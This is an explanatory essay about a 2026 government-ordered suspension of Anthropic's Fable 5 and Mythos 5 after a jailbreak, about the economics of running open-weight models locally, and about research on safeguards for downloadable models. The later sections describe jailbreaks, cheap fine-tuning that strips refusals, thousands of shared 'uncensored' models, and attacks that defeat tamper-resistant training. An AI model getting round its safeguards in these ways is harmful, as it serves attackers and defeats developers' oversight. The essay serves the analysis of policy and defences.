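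The government may have had better evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He didn't give the committee the details of that evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

The suspension also took the models away from people working on safety. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Security teams that had used Fable 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software had to switch to weaker models, although the attackers they faced might never have used Fable 5.

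Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. This is a good argument for cloud models, because the company could install the classifier for every user without their help. It is a weaker argument for turning a model off. Fable 5 already passed requests that its safeguards blocked to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent all security-related coding there while it built the classifier and left the rest of the model running. A full shutdown would have been much easier to justify if someone had found a jailbreak that gave access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities, because Anthropic rates that model better at exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

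### Customers without an appeal

Some users hardly noticed the suspension. The woman with low ferritin could have asked Opus 4.8 about her blood test and probably received an equally useful answer. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products were worse off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model could be particularly at risk. Even switching to Opus 4.8 might require a company to retest its product or check its promises to customers.

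Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and has some Canadian developers working in Canada, sued the government over the order on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. The suspension disrupted Legion's work but ended before the company could get a ruling on whether the order was legal.

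There was a serious legal question about whether remote use of a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, advising that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives none of the underlying code or technology. The government might reply that foreign companies can extract much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument weak because US rules already allow a company to give foreigners in the country the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

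Customers would have struggled to contest the order even with more time. The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on public comment and judicial review. Legion therefore had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers. Kessler told the House committee that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export license applications. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick asking for his evidence and the conditions under which Anthropic could restore access. The June 30 letter ending the suspension included no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department acted again.

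Users also got back a different model. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding, and some users complained that Fable 5 would no longer answer basic biology questions. A programmer who had paid for Fable 5 in June might get Opus 4.8 for some of the same tasks in July. Anthropic did tell users when it sent a request to Opus 4.8, but users had no part in the negotiations that produced these limits.

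This makes revocation a clear example of domination in Pettit's sense, although part of the power over Anthropic's customers belonged to a government department with which most of them had no contract. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, warns against reading the order as a deliberate attack on America's allies, and allows in *The Anthropic episode* that it may have reflected a legitimate security concern. Even so, a Canadian developer who lost access could not find out what the concern was or show that it had nothing to do with his work.

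### If Anthropic had published the weights

If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights online on June 9, people would have had three days to download them before Lutnick wrote his letter. He would also have had little legal basis for the letter, because US export rules generally don't cover unclassified software that its owner has made freely available to the public. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts posting on a public website as publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule the Trump administration later rescinded, likewise applied only to certain closed weights.

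The government could still have asked websites to delete the file and pressed cloud companies to stop running it. That might have greatly affected ordinary users, because a model as capable as Fable 5 would probably need far more memory than a home computer has, and most people would depend on a company to host it. But a foreign intelligence service could afford its own machines, so the order would have cut off many lawful users without stopping the people it named as the danger.

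Anthropic couldn't have fixed the flaw for everyone either. It could have published its new classifier or a safer set of weights, but someone who wanted to use the jailbreak would have kept the original file.

US officials faced this problem in July, when the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived talk of banning Chinese models. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that officials acknowledged they couldn't realistically remove copies that companies were already running themselves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes the alternatives they considered, including government purchasing rules, threats to put companies on a trade blacklist and public pressure on American businesses that used the models. These measures might persuade a bank to stop using Kimi K3, but they wouldn't deter a ransomware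 gang, which has no government contracts to lose.

In August the White House finished its voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release, and left out open-weight models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Officials may have wanted to encourage American companies to publish more models, and a safety review has limited value if anyone can download the weights and strip out the safeguards. But open weights make a review before release more important, because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterward.

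A developer can keep a model closed at first and publish its weights later, but it can't take back weights it has published. Waiting gives people time to find the worst flaws while the developer can still fix them for every user. It also gives competitors time to catch up, after which withdrawing the model would prevent less harm, so losing the ability to withdraw it matters less. However, users who want an independent copy have to wait, and the wait may be long if the developer has no commercial reason to publish.

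Those users benefit when nobody can recall a model's weights. If Legion had run Fable 5 on its own machines, its Canadian developers could have kept working through the suspension. *Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu becoming fallback options for businesses within the same week. If the government had been right about the danger, local copies of Fable 5 would have been just as useful to an attacker.

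### Rules for changing and recalling models

The power to recall a model doesn't have to be as arbitrary as it was in June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a US agency with a range of responses. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency could require a patch and closer monitoring. For a somewhat more serious problem, it could restrict access. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim before imposing a temporary measure, and 30 days to publish its findings. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and companies could challenge them in court.

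Under these rules the Amazon report would probably have led to a patch, and Legion might never have lost access. The deadlines would help less, because the suspension lasted 18 days and Anthropic's customers could have had their model back before the government owed them a written explanation. A short statement of reasons within a few days would be more useful to them, even if it left out technical details that might help an attacker. The 72-hour check is also risky, because a truly dangerous jailbreak could do a lot of damage in three days.

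Advance notice makes little sense in an emergency, since attackers would know how long they had left. But there was no such emergency when OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning in August 2025. For ordinary retirements, a provider could give several months' notice, keep the old version available for a fee and let users export their conversations in a format other services can read. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could then bring a retired model back, but the promise doesn't give users any right to use it.

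Providers could also publish a list of changes and mark each answer with the version and settings that produced it. The Claude Code users who chose "high" effort and got "low" would then have found out without reading logs. When a provider excludes a customer because of ownership or nationality, it could name the rule it applied and let someone outside the original team review the decision. The provider could still block an attacker first and hear the appeal afterward.

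Large customers can negotiate some of these protections. Spencer Fane advises companies to ask for prompt notice of government action, lower fees during a suspension, help moving to another model and the right to cancel if the suspension lasts too long. Someone with a $20 subscription has to accept the standard terms, so only a law or a public commitment by the provider would give them the same protection.

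Better identification of users would make recalls narrower, but it could also make them easier to order. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans and cut off only foreigners. Fewer people would have lost access, though the Canadians at Legion still would have. The government would have faced less pressure from American customers to lift the order.

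## What running a model on one's own machine requires and gives

Only the user can switch off a model that runs on their own computer, but the computer needs enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to make it worth using. Both requirements can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and they explain why most people who use the best open-weight models still do so through a data center.

### Memory

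A computer has to keep a model's weights in memory while the model runs. If the model has *N* parameters and the file stores each one in *b* bits, the weights take up

*N* × *b* / 8 bytes,

because a byte has eight bits. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and at that size a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB, more than most laptops have. At 4 bits it needs 15 GB, which fits on a laptop with 24 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, so it would need about 1,400 GB, or the memory of nearly sixty such laptops.

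The conversation takes up memory too, because the program saves intermediate results for every token so far. If a model has 48 layers and saves two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, each token adds 48 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.2 MB. A question about ferritin and its answer might come to 1,000 tokens and add 0.2 GB. Medical records totaling 30,000 tokens would add about 6 GB. With 15 GB of weights already loaded, the 24 GB laptop would have only 3 GB left for everything else.

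### Quantization

Quantization means storing weights in fewer bits than the developer used in training. The program divides the weights into small groups and saves one scale per group, plus a small whole number for each weight.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70 and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. The scale is 0.10, so a weight of 0.23 is stored as 2 and read back as 0.20, and no weight in the group changes by more than 0.05. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and 0.23 would become 0. Smaller groups limit the damage from such outliers, but the scales take up space. With a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, a "4-bit" file uses 4.5 bits per weight, so the model with 30 billion parameters needs about 17 GB instead of 15.

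Models usually lose little quality when their weights are stored at lower precision, down to about 4 bits each. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic et al., 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format lost essentially nothing, another lost 1 to 3 percent of accuracy, and storing the weights in 4 bits did about as well as 8-bit methods. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2023) found that 4 bits was almost always the best choice for a given amount of memory. Someone with 15 GB to spare would generally get better results from a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits than from a 15-billion-parameter model at 8 bits.

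Both papers tested models that are now old. An average can also hide a larger loss on long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil the later steps. Some developers avoid part of this loss by training the model to work at low precision from the start. But published test scores often come from a version running at full precision in a data center, so someone with a heavily compressed copy may get worse answers than the scores suggest.

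### Speed

To write one token, the processor has to read from memory every weight that the token uses. When the computer serves only one person, this reading takes longer than the calculations, so the ceiling on speed is

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token,

where memory bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second.

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups at a time. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, has 15 billion parameters but uses only 2.77 billion per token, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The computer still has to hold all 15 billion in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released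 on December 1, 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and uses about 55 billion per token.

The table gives the ceilings for three machines. The laptop has 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 120 GB per second. The workstation has a graphics card with 32 GB and 1,800 GB per second. The server has eight processors, each with 141 GB and 4,800 GB per second.

| Machine | Model | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
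|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Dense, 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 15 GB | 8 |
| Laptop | MiniCPM5, 15 billion parameters | 7.5 GB | 1.4 GB | 87 |
| Workstation | Dense, 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 15 GB | 120 |
| Server | Amazon Ergo, 1.1 trillion parameters | 550 GB | 27.5 GB | 1,400 |

Real speeds are lower, particularly on the server, whose eight processors have to keep exchanging results.

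Eight tokens a second is enough for the woman with the blood test, because a 400-token explanation would take 50 seconds and appear a little faster than most people read. That speed is far too slow for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model from Alibaba, wrote about 110,000 tokens per task in a set of difficult tests. The laptop, at its ceiling of about 9 tokens a second, would need almost three and a half hours per task, while the workstation would need about 14 minutes.

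Inkling 2 Mini, the subject of that article, gets the same overall score as Qwen3.8 27B but requires the laptop to read much less data from memory. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, and it sends each token through half of its layers three times, which adds computation without making the file larger. If the laptop has to read the repeated layers again on each pass, it reads about 2.7 GB per token and can write up to 44 tokens a second. The model writes more than Qwen, about 152,000 tokens per task, but at that speed the laptop would finish a task in under an hour.

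### Batching

A cloud provider can read a model's weights once and use them to process many customers' tokens. This is called batching, and it is the main reason the cloud is cheap.

Suppose a provider rents a processor with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second for $3 an hour and runs a dense model that takes up 15 GB. The processor can read all the weights 320 times a second. With one customer, it writes 320 tokens a second, or about 1.15 million an hour, at a cost of $2.60 per million. With 50 customers, each reading produces 50 tokens, so the processor can write up to 16,000 tokens a second and the cost falls to about 5 cents per million.

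In practice the saving is less than fiftyfold, because the processor must read each customer's saved conversation separately, and with enough customers the calculations become the bottleneck. Mixture-of-experts models also need bigger batches, because different customers' tokens use different experts. A provider with thousands of customers can fill those batches at almost any hour, while a personal computer sits idle for most of the day. Under Grosch's law, large computers were cheaper per unit of power when they were new, but batching saves money on a processor of any size, as long as enough requests arrive together.

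An individual can use batching too. A programmer who runs ten automated agents at once on different parts of a project lets the workstation write ten tokens each time it reads the model's weights. Someone who asks one question at a time gets no benefit from batching.

### How far behind the models are

The answer depends on whether "open-weight models" means the best ones or the ones that fit on a computer people own.

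In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, but the lag keeps growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

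Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For the four-month estimate, Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if, given the uncertainty in the scores, there was at least a 5 percent chance that it was the better model. When Epoch required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills, with about seven months for a test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months for hacking.

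Even these figures may be too low, because closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch also points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public tests.

Artificial Analysis (2026) provided some evidence for this in October, when it rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a combined score for coding, science, office work and general knowledge. In the new version, 60 percent of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leading model in the old version and 12 behind in the new one. But the company also changed the subjects, adding a test of scientific research tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63 percent, so part of the wider gap probably reflects a real weakness in science. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored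 highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

Three months is a long time at the current pace, so a three-month lag doesn't mean that the models are almost as good. The lag also describes models that hardly anyone can run at home. Artificial Analysis' autumn results, including *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), allow a comparison of models by the machine needed to run them.

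| Model | Where it can run | Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's servers | 62 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | A large server | 46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's servers | 28 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | A laptop with plenty of memory | 20 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | An ordinary laptop | 11 |

Moving from the large server to the laptop lowers the score more than moving from GPT-6.2 Astra to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, scores well above any model in the table that fits on a laptop. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

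Many everyday questions are easier than these tests, which are deliberately hard. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who argue that computing could shift back to personal machines, tested more than 20 small models on a million real chat and reasoning questions and found that the models could answer 88.7 percent of them correctly. The study covered only single questions with single answers, so it is a good guide to how well small models can explain a blood test, but not to how well they can build software over several hours. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, similarly reports that people save a great deal of money once an open model can do a given task, but that many keep paying for the best closed models because those keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

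### What it costs

Thinking Machines offers Inkling 2 Mini both as a paid cloud service and as a download, which allows a fair comparison of cloud and local use. The cloud service charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

Suppose someone buys a workstation for $4,000, including $2,500 for the graphics card, and uses it for three years. The hardware costs $111 a month. Suppose also that the workstation uses 500 watts when busy, electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the workstation generates 300 tokens a second (less than half its maximum), and the prompts are short enough to ignore.

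| Tokens written per month | Rented from Thinking Machines | Own workstation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million (20 questions a day) | $0.30 | $111 |
| 273 million (about 8.4 hours of work a day) | $136 | $136 |
| 778 million (day and night) | $389 | $183 |

Buying a workstation to ask 20 questions a day is a bad deal, because even with GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million output tokens, the answers would cost only about $24 a month. For someone who already owns a suitable laptop, the same questions would cost a few cents in electricity. Owning the workstation becomes cheaper than renting if it's busy more than about a third of the time, which is realistic for a business that processes documents all day but not for most individuals.

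Calculations based on short prompts leave out an important expense of automated work, the text the model has to read. Artificial Analysis paid $0.59 for each of its test tasks on Inkling 2 Mini. Output accounted for only about 8 cents of that, and the rest went on input, which the model often had to read repeatedly. The owner of a workstation would instead have to wait while the model read it. GPT-6 Luna scored 8 points higher for $0.15 a task, so someone who only wants cheap answers and doesn't mind a closed model may do better with a small closed model than with either option in the table.

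Falling prices make it riskier to buy hardware. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $389 monthly bill would drop to about $30 within a year, less than the cost of the workstation's electricity. However, part of that fall presumably comes from more efficient models, which the workstation's owner can also download.

One person can rarely justify owning or renting a whole server to run the biggest models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a price of $10 per million output tokens and a speed of 77 tokens a second. One person using it at that speed around the clock would get 200 million tokens a month for about $2,000. If a server large enough to run the model rents for $30 an hour, renting one for a single user costs $21,600 a month. A company with hundreds of employees could spread that cost over many simultaneous requests,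 but it would then be a small cloud provider for its staff.

### How people use open-weight models

Downloads are easy to count, but the totals don't show how many people run models on their own machines. Meta announced in March 2025 that downloads of its Llama models had passed one billion, which can't mean a billion people. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counts requests for a model's files. If a company's testing system fetches a fresh copy every time a programmer changes some code, it can add thousands of downloads without anyone asking the model a question. Conversely, an administrator may download a file once and copy it to 500 computers. Download counts also don't distinguish models run on laptops from those run in data centers.

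Hosted traffic measures real use, but none of that use is local. OpenRouter's figure of 40 trillion tokens a week for Chinese open-weight models understates hosted use because it leaves out customers who deal directly with a host. Token counts also give a lot of weight to automated programming, since one long task can use as many tokens as hundreds of ordinary conversations.

Truly local use is mostly invisible because it stays on the user's machine, which also keeps it private. Some of the only direct evidence is the 175,000 exposed Ollama servers that SentinelOne and Censys found. This is a minimum because the survey could only find people who had opened their computers to the internet, usually by mistake, and nobody can count those who kept the default settings. It is also rough because some of the servers were rented machines. The models that Google and Apple build into browsers and phones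 probably reach many more devices than Ollama does, but their users don't control the weights.

Open-weight models therefore appear to be used very heavily, with much of that use in data centers. The evidence doesn't support any particular estimate of how many people run a model at home.

### What the user gains

A local model stays the same until its owner decides to replace it, so a researcher can repeat an experiment two years later with the same weights. It also works without an internet connection, such as on a ship, in a power cut with a charged battery, or in a hospital that keeps its records system offline.

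When a model runs on the user's own machine, no company can add refusals beyond those the developer trained into the weights, or later decide that a topic has become too sensitive. A historian of mass shootings whose cloud service has started to give shorter answers could go back to an older model saved on their machine and get the same answers it gave before.

The owner can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Changing every weight takes far more memory than running the model, so people commonly use a method called low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and, for each large table of weights, trains two narrow tables whose product is added to it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million weights, while two tables of 4,096 by 16 contain 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. A clinic could use this method to teach a model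 the style of its discharge letters without sending any letters to a provider. Some cloud providers also offer fine-tuning, but the customer has to upload the examples and loses the fine-tuned model if the provider retires the underlying one.

### What stays with the developer

A developer that publishes one version's weights may withhold the next version's. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's service. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but not others, such as Qwen3-Max. Users still have the older models, but these fall further behind as closed models improve.

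Most developers also keep the training data secret, so a user who suspects that a model learned something false can only check its answers against a source they trust.

This is a poor way to find flaws that appear only in particular circumstances. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a controlled test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Its researchers ran the weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results. They gave the model the same programming tasks many times, changing only the background details, and checked the code for serious security flaws. When the requests contained no politically sensitive details, 19 percent of the programs had such flaws. The share rose to 27.2 percent when the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45 percent of requests for code connected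 to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after working out a plan for the program.

The location of a control system has nothing to do with how to write secure code for it, so the difference must come from something the model learned in training. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have had unintended side effects, and didn't find that DeepSeek had caused the difference deliberately. The result applies to one model, which was already ten months old at the time, and closed models may have similar flaws.

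A programmer working for a Tibetan organization could run DeepSeek-R1 offline, keep every request private, and still get less secure code than a programmer elsewhere. Fine-tuning might help, but only if the programmer knew what to correct, and a flaw that affects 8 extra programs in every 100 is easy to miss. Open weights made the flaw easier to discover because CrowdStrike could run thousands of tests on a copy that nobody could change partway through. Anyone who doubts the result can download the same file and repeat the tests.

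## Safeguards on downloaded models and the evidence on misuse

Developers train both closed and open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can alter them until the refusals stop. Researchers are therefore looking for safeguards that still work after the weights are changed. The added harm from a downloaded model also depends on what attackers could already do without it and on how many attackers use one. The number of attackers using these models is very hard to observe.

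### Filters around a model and refusals inside it

The filters that a cloud provider uses to check requests and answers are separate programs from the model. A developer can publish them along with the weights, and a company that builds a product on an open-weight model may want to run them, but a criminal running the model at home can leave them out.

A downloaded model can still refuse requests, because the developer trains refusals into its weights. If the woman with low ferritin asked the model on her laptop how to poison someone, it would probably refuse. But further training can weaken or remove these refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. Even if a model withstands thousands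 of steps of such training, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to run more steps than that.

Removing a model's safeguards takes few resources because the model's knowledge remains after it is trained to refuse. A model acquires most of that knowledge early in training, from trillions of tokens of text, and learns to refuse later. An attacker only has to stop the refusals and doesn't have to teach the model chemistry or programming.

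Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes has this effect. A clinic that trained a model on its discharge letters could end up with one that refuses less often, and might not notice unless it tested for that.

Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to alter one themselves. Someone with the skill can do it once and post the result for others to download. One person's work may supply a thousand users, so the difficulty of removing a safeguard protects the public less than it seems to.

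Some open-weight models have weak refusals to begin with. GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Three months earlier, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

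### How many altered models there are

Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose labels advertised this change and found 8,608 model repositories. Sokhansanj then tested 20 representative altered models with unsafe requests. They complied 80 percent of the time on average, compared with about 19 percent for unaltered models.

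More than half of the 8,608 repositories used a file format intended for ordinary computers. The number of different models is smaller than 8,608, because people often post the same altered model several times in different sizes. But a search of public pages also misses any altered model that was kept private.

The total is also weak evidence of crime. A novelist may want a model that will write a convincing murderer, and the historian whose cloud service stopped discussing mass attacks in detail may want a model that will discuss them. But an altered model can be worse for its own user. If the alteration also removed the model's tendency to suggest a helpline, a person in distress would lose one of the few protections that a local model offers.

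### Leaving dangerous material out of training

One way to protect an open-weight model from misuse is to remove dangerous material from its training data, so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text relevant to biological weapons filtered out. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training required.

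The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 3,000 novels. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models whose protection was added after training.

However, a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers put the relevant text into the prompt, the model could answer questions about it. A local user could connect the model to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers, and no provider would see the request. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues add that another attempt at filtering failed on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so success may depend on the details.

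Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biological knowledge. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that much of the latter consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out for itself. Software flaws are usually ordinary programming mistakes, and a model that can find them in order to fix them can also do much of what an attack requires.

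Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it received more training. Andreas Maier (2026), in the newsletter *Andreas' AI Morning Read*, explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. For comparison, it also trained a version with both left in.

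Both versions took a test that Moonshot built from real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
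| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal prevented 9.5 of those, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so Moonshot started from weights that already held some of this knowledge, whereas O'Brien's models had never been trained on the filtered material. The comparison doesn't show how much training an attacker would need to recover the 9.5 points.

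### Training that resists alteration

Other researchers leave the dangerous knowledge in the data and try to make the finished model hard to change. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method for this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). While training the model to withhold dangerous knowledge, they repeatedly simulated attacks meant to restore it and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would fail. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the protection held against many attacks that quickly broke earlier methods.

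Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2024) then tested this and a similar method, and found that modest changes to the attacks could defeat both. A defense trained against some attacks may fail against one that its designers didn't simulate. Casper and colleagues find a similar pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defenses resist hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best defenses last for only several hundred training steps. The more durable defenses also tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

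### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A third approach, modular training, steers dangerous knowledge into one part of the model so that the developer can delete that part before publishing the weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues tried this with a small model trained on English Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Text about biology could change only a reserved set of weights, which the researchers deleted after training.

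This can work even when some of the data is badly labeled. If an ordinary filter misses a few biology articles, the whole model learns from them. In the modular model, the reserved weights already store biology, so what the model learns from unlabeled biology articles tends to be stored there too. When the data contained labeling mistakes, the method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

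The method could let a developer keep the complete model on its own servers for approved biologists and publish a version without the biology weights. But the model in this experiment had 254 million parameters. Kimi K3 has about 11,000 times as many, and nobody knows how neatly knowledge would separate in a model that large. It might also be impossible to separate hacking from programming. Like a filtered model, a model without its biology weights could still use information from a biology paper that its user supplied.

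### Marginal risk

A dangerous model can still add little danger if people already have others like it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do, so estimating it means comparing two worlds that are the same except for the release:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals a year try to break into small businesses, and 20 percent succeed using the best model they can already download. Publishing a new model that raises the success rate to 22 percent would add 1,000 × (0.22 − 0.20) = 20 break-ins a year.

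Now suppose the same model is the first of its strength, and criminals without it succeed only 5 percent of the time. Publishing it would add 1,000 × (0.22 − 0.05) = 170 break-ins a year, more than eight times as many as in the previous case, even though the file is the same. If another developer were going to publish an equally strong model six months later, this release would be responsible for only half a year of extra harm, or 85 break-ins.

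OpenAI researchers made this kind of comparison before the company published gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace et al., 2025), they trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The retrained model was weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high risk. On biology tests it was about as good as the best existing open-weight models or slightly better, so the researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little. Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its Inkling models, including versions trained to comply with harmful requests, and found them comparable to models that people could already download.

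These tests are much more useful than checking whether the original model refuses, but the result depends a lot on which models the developer chooses for comparison. Closed models make a poor baseline if attackers can't use them freely. An attacker using o3 for a crime would have to get past its filters and might lose the account, while someone with a copy of gpt-oss could work undisturbed. An open-weight model that is slightly weaker than a closed one can therefore still be the most useful model for an attacker.

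The framework by Tse and colleagues recommends lighter precautions the further a model is behind the best closed models. This seems too lenient for a model that is well behind them but more capable than anything people can already download. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes such models.

Test scores also may not reflect changes in who can use a model. If a new model is only as good at hacking as an older one but runs on a laptop instead of a $30-an-hour server, many more people can use it. Thinking Machines therefore considered both whether Inkling had new abilities and whether it would make existing ones easier to use.

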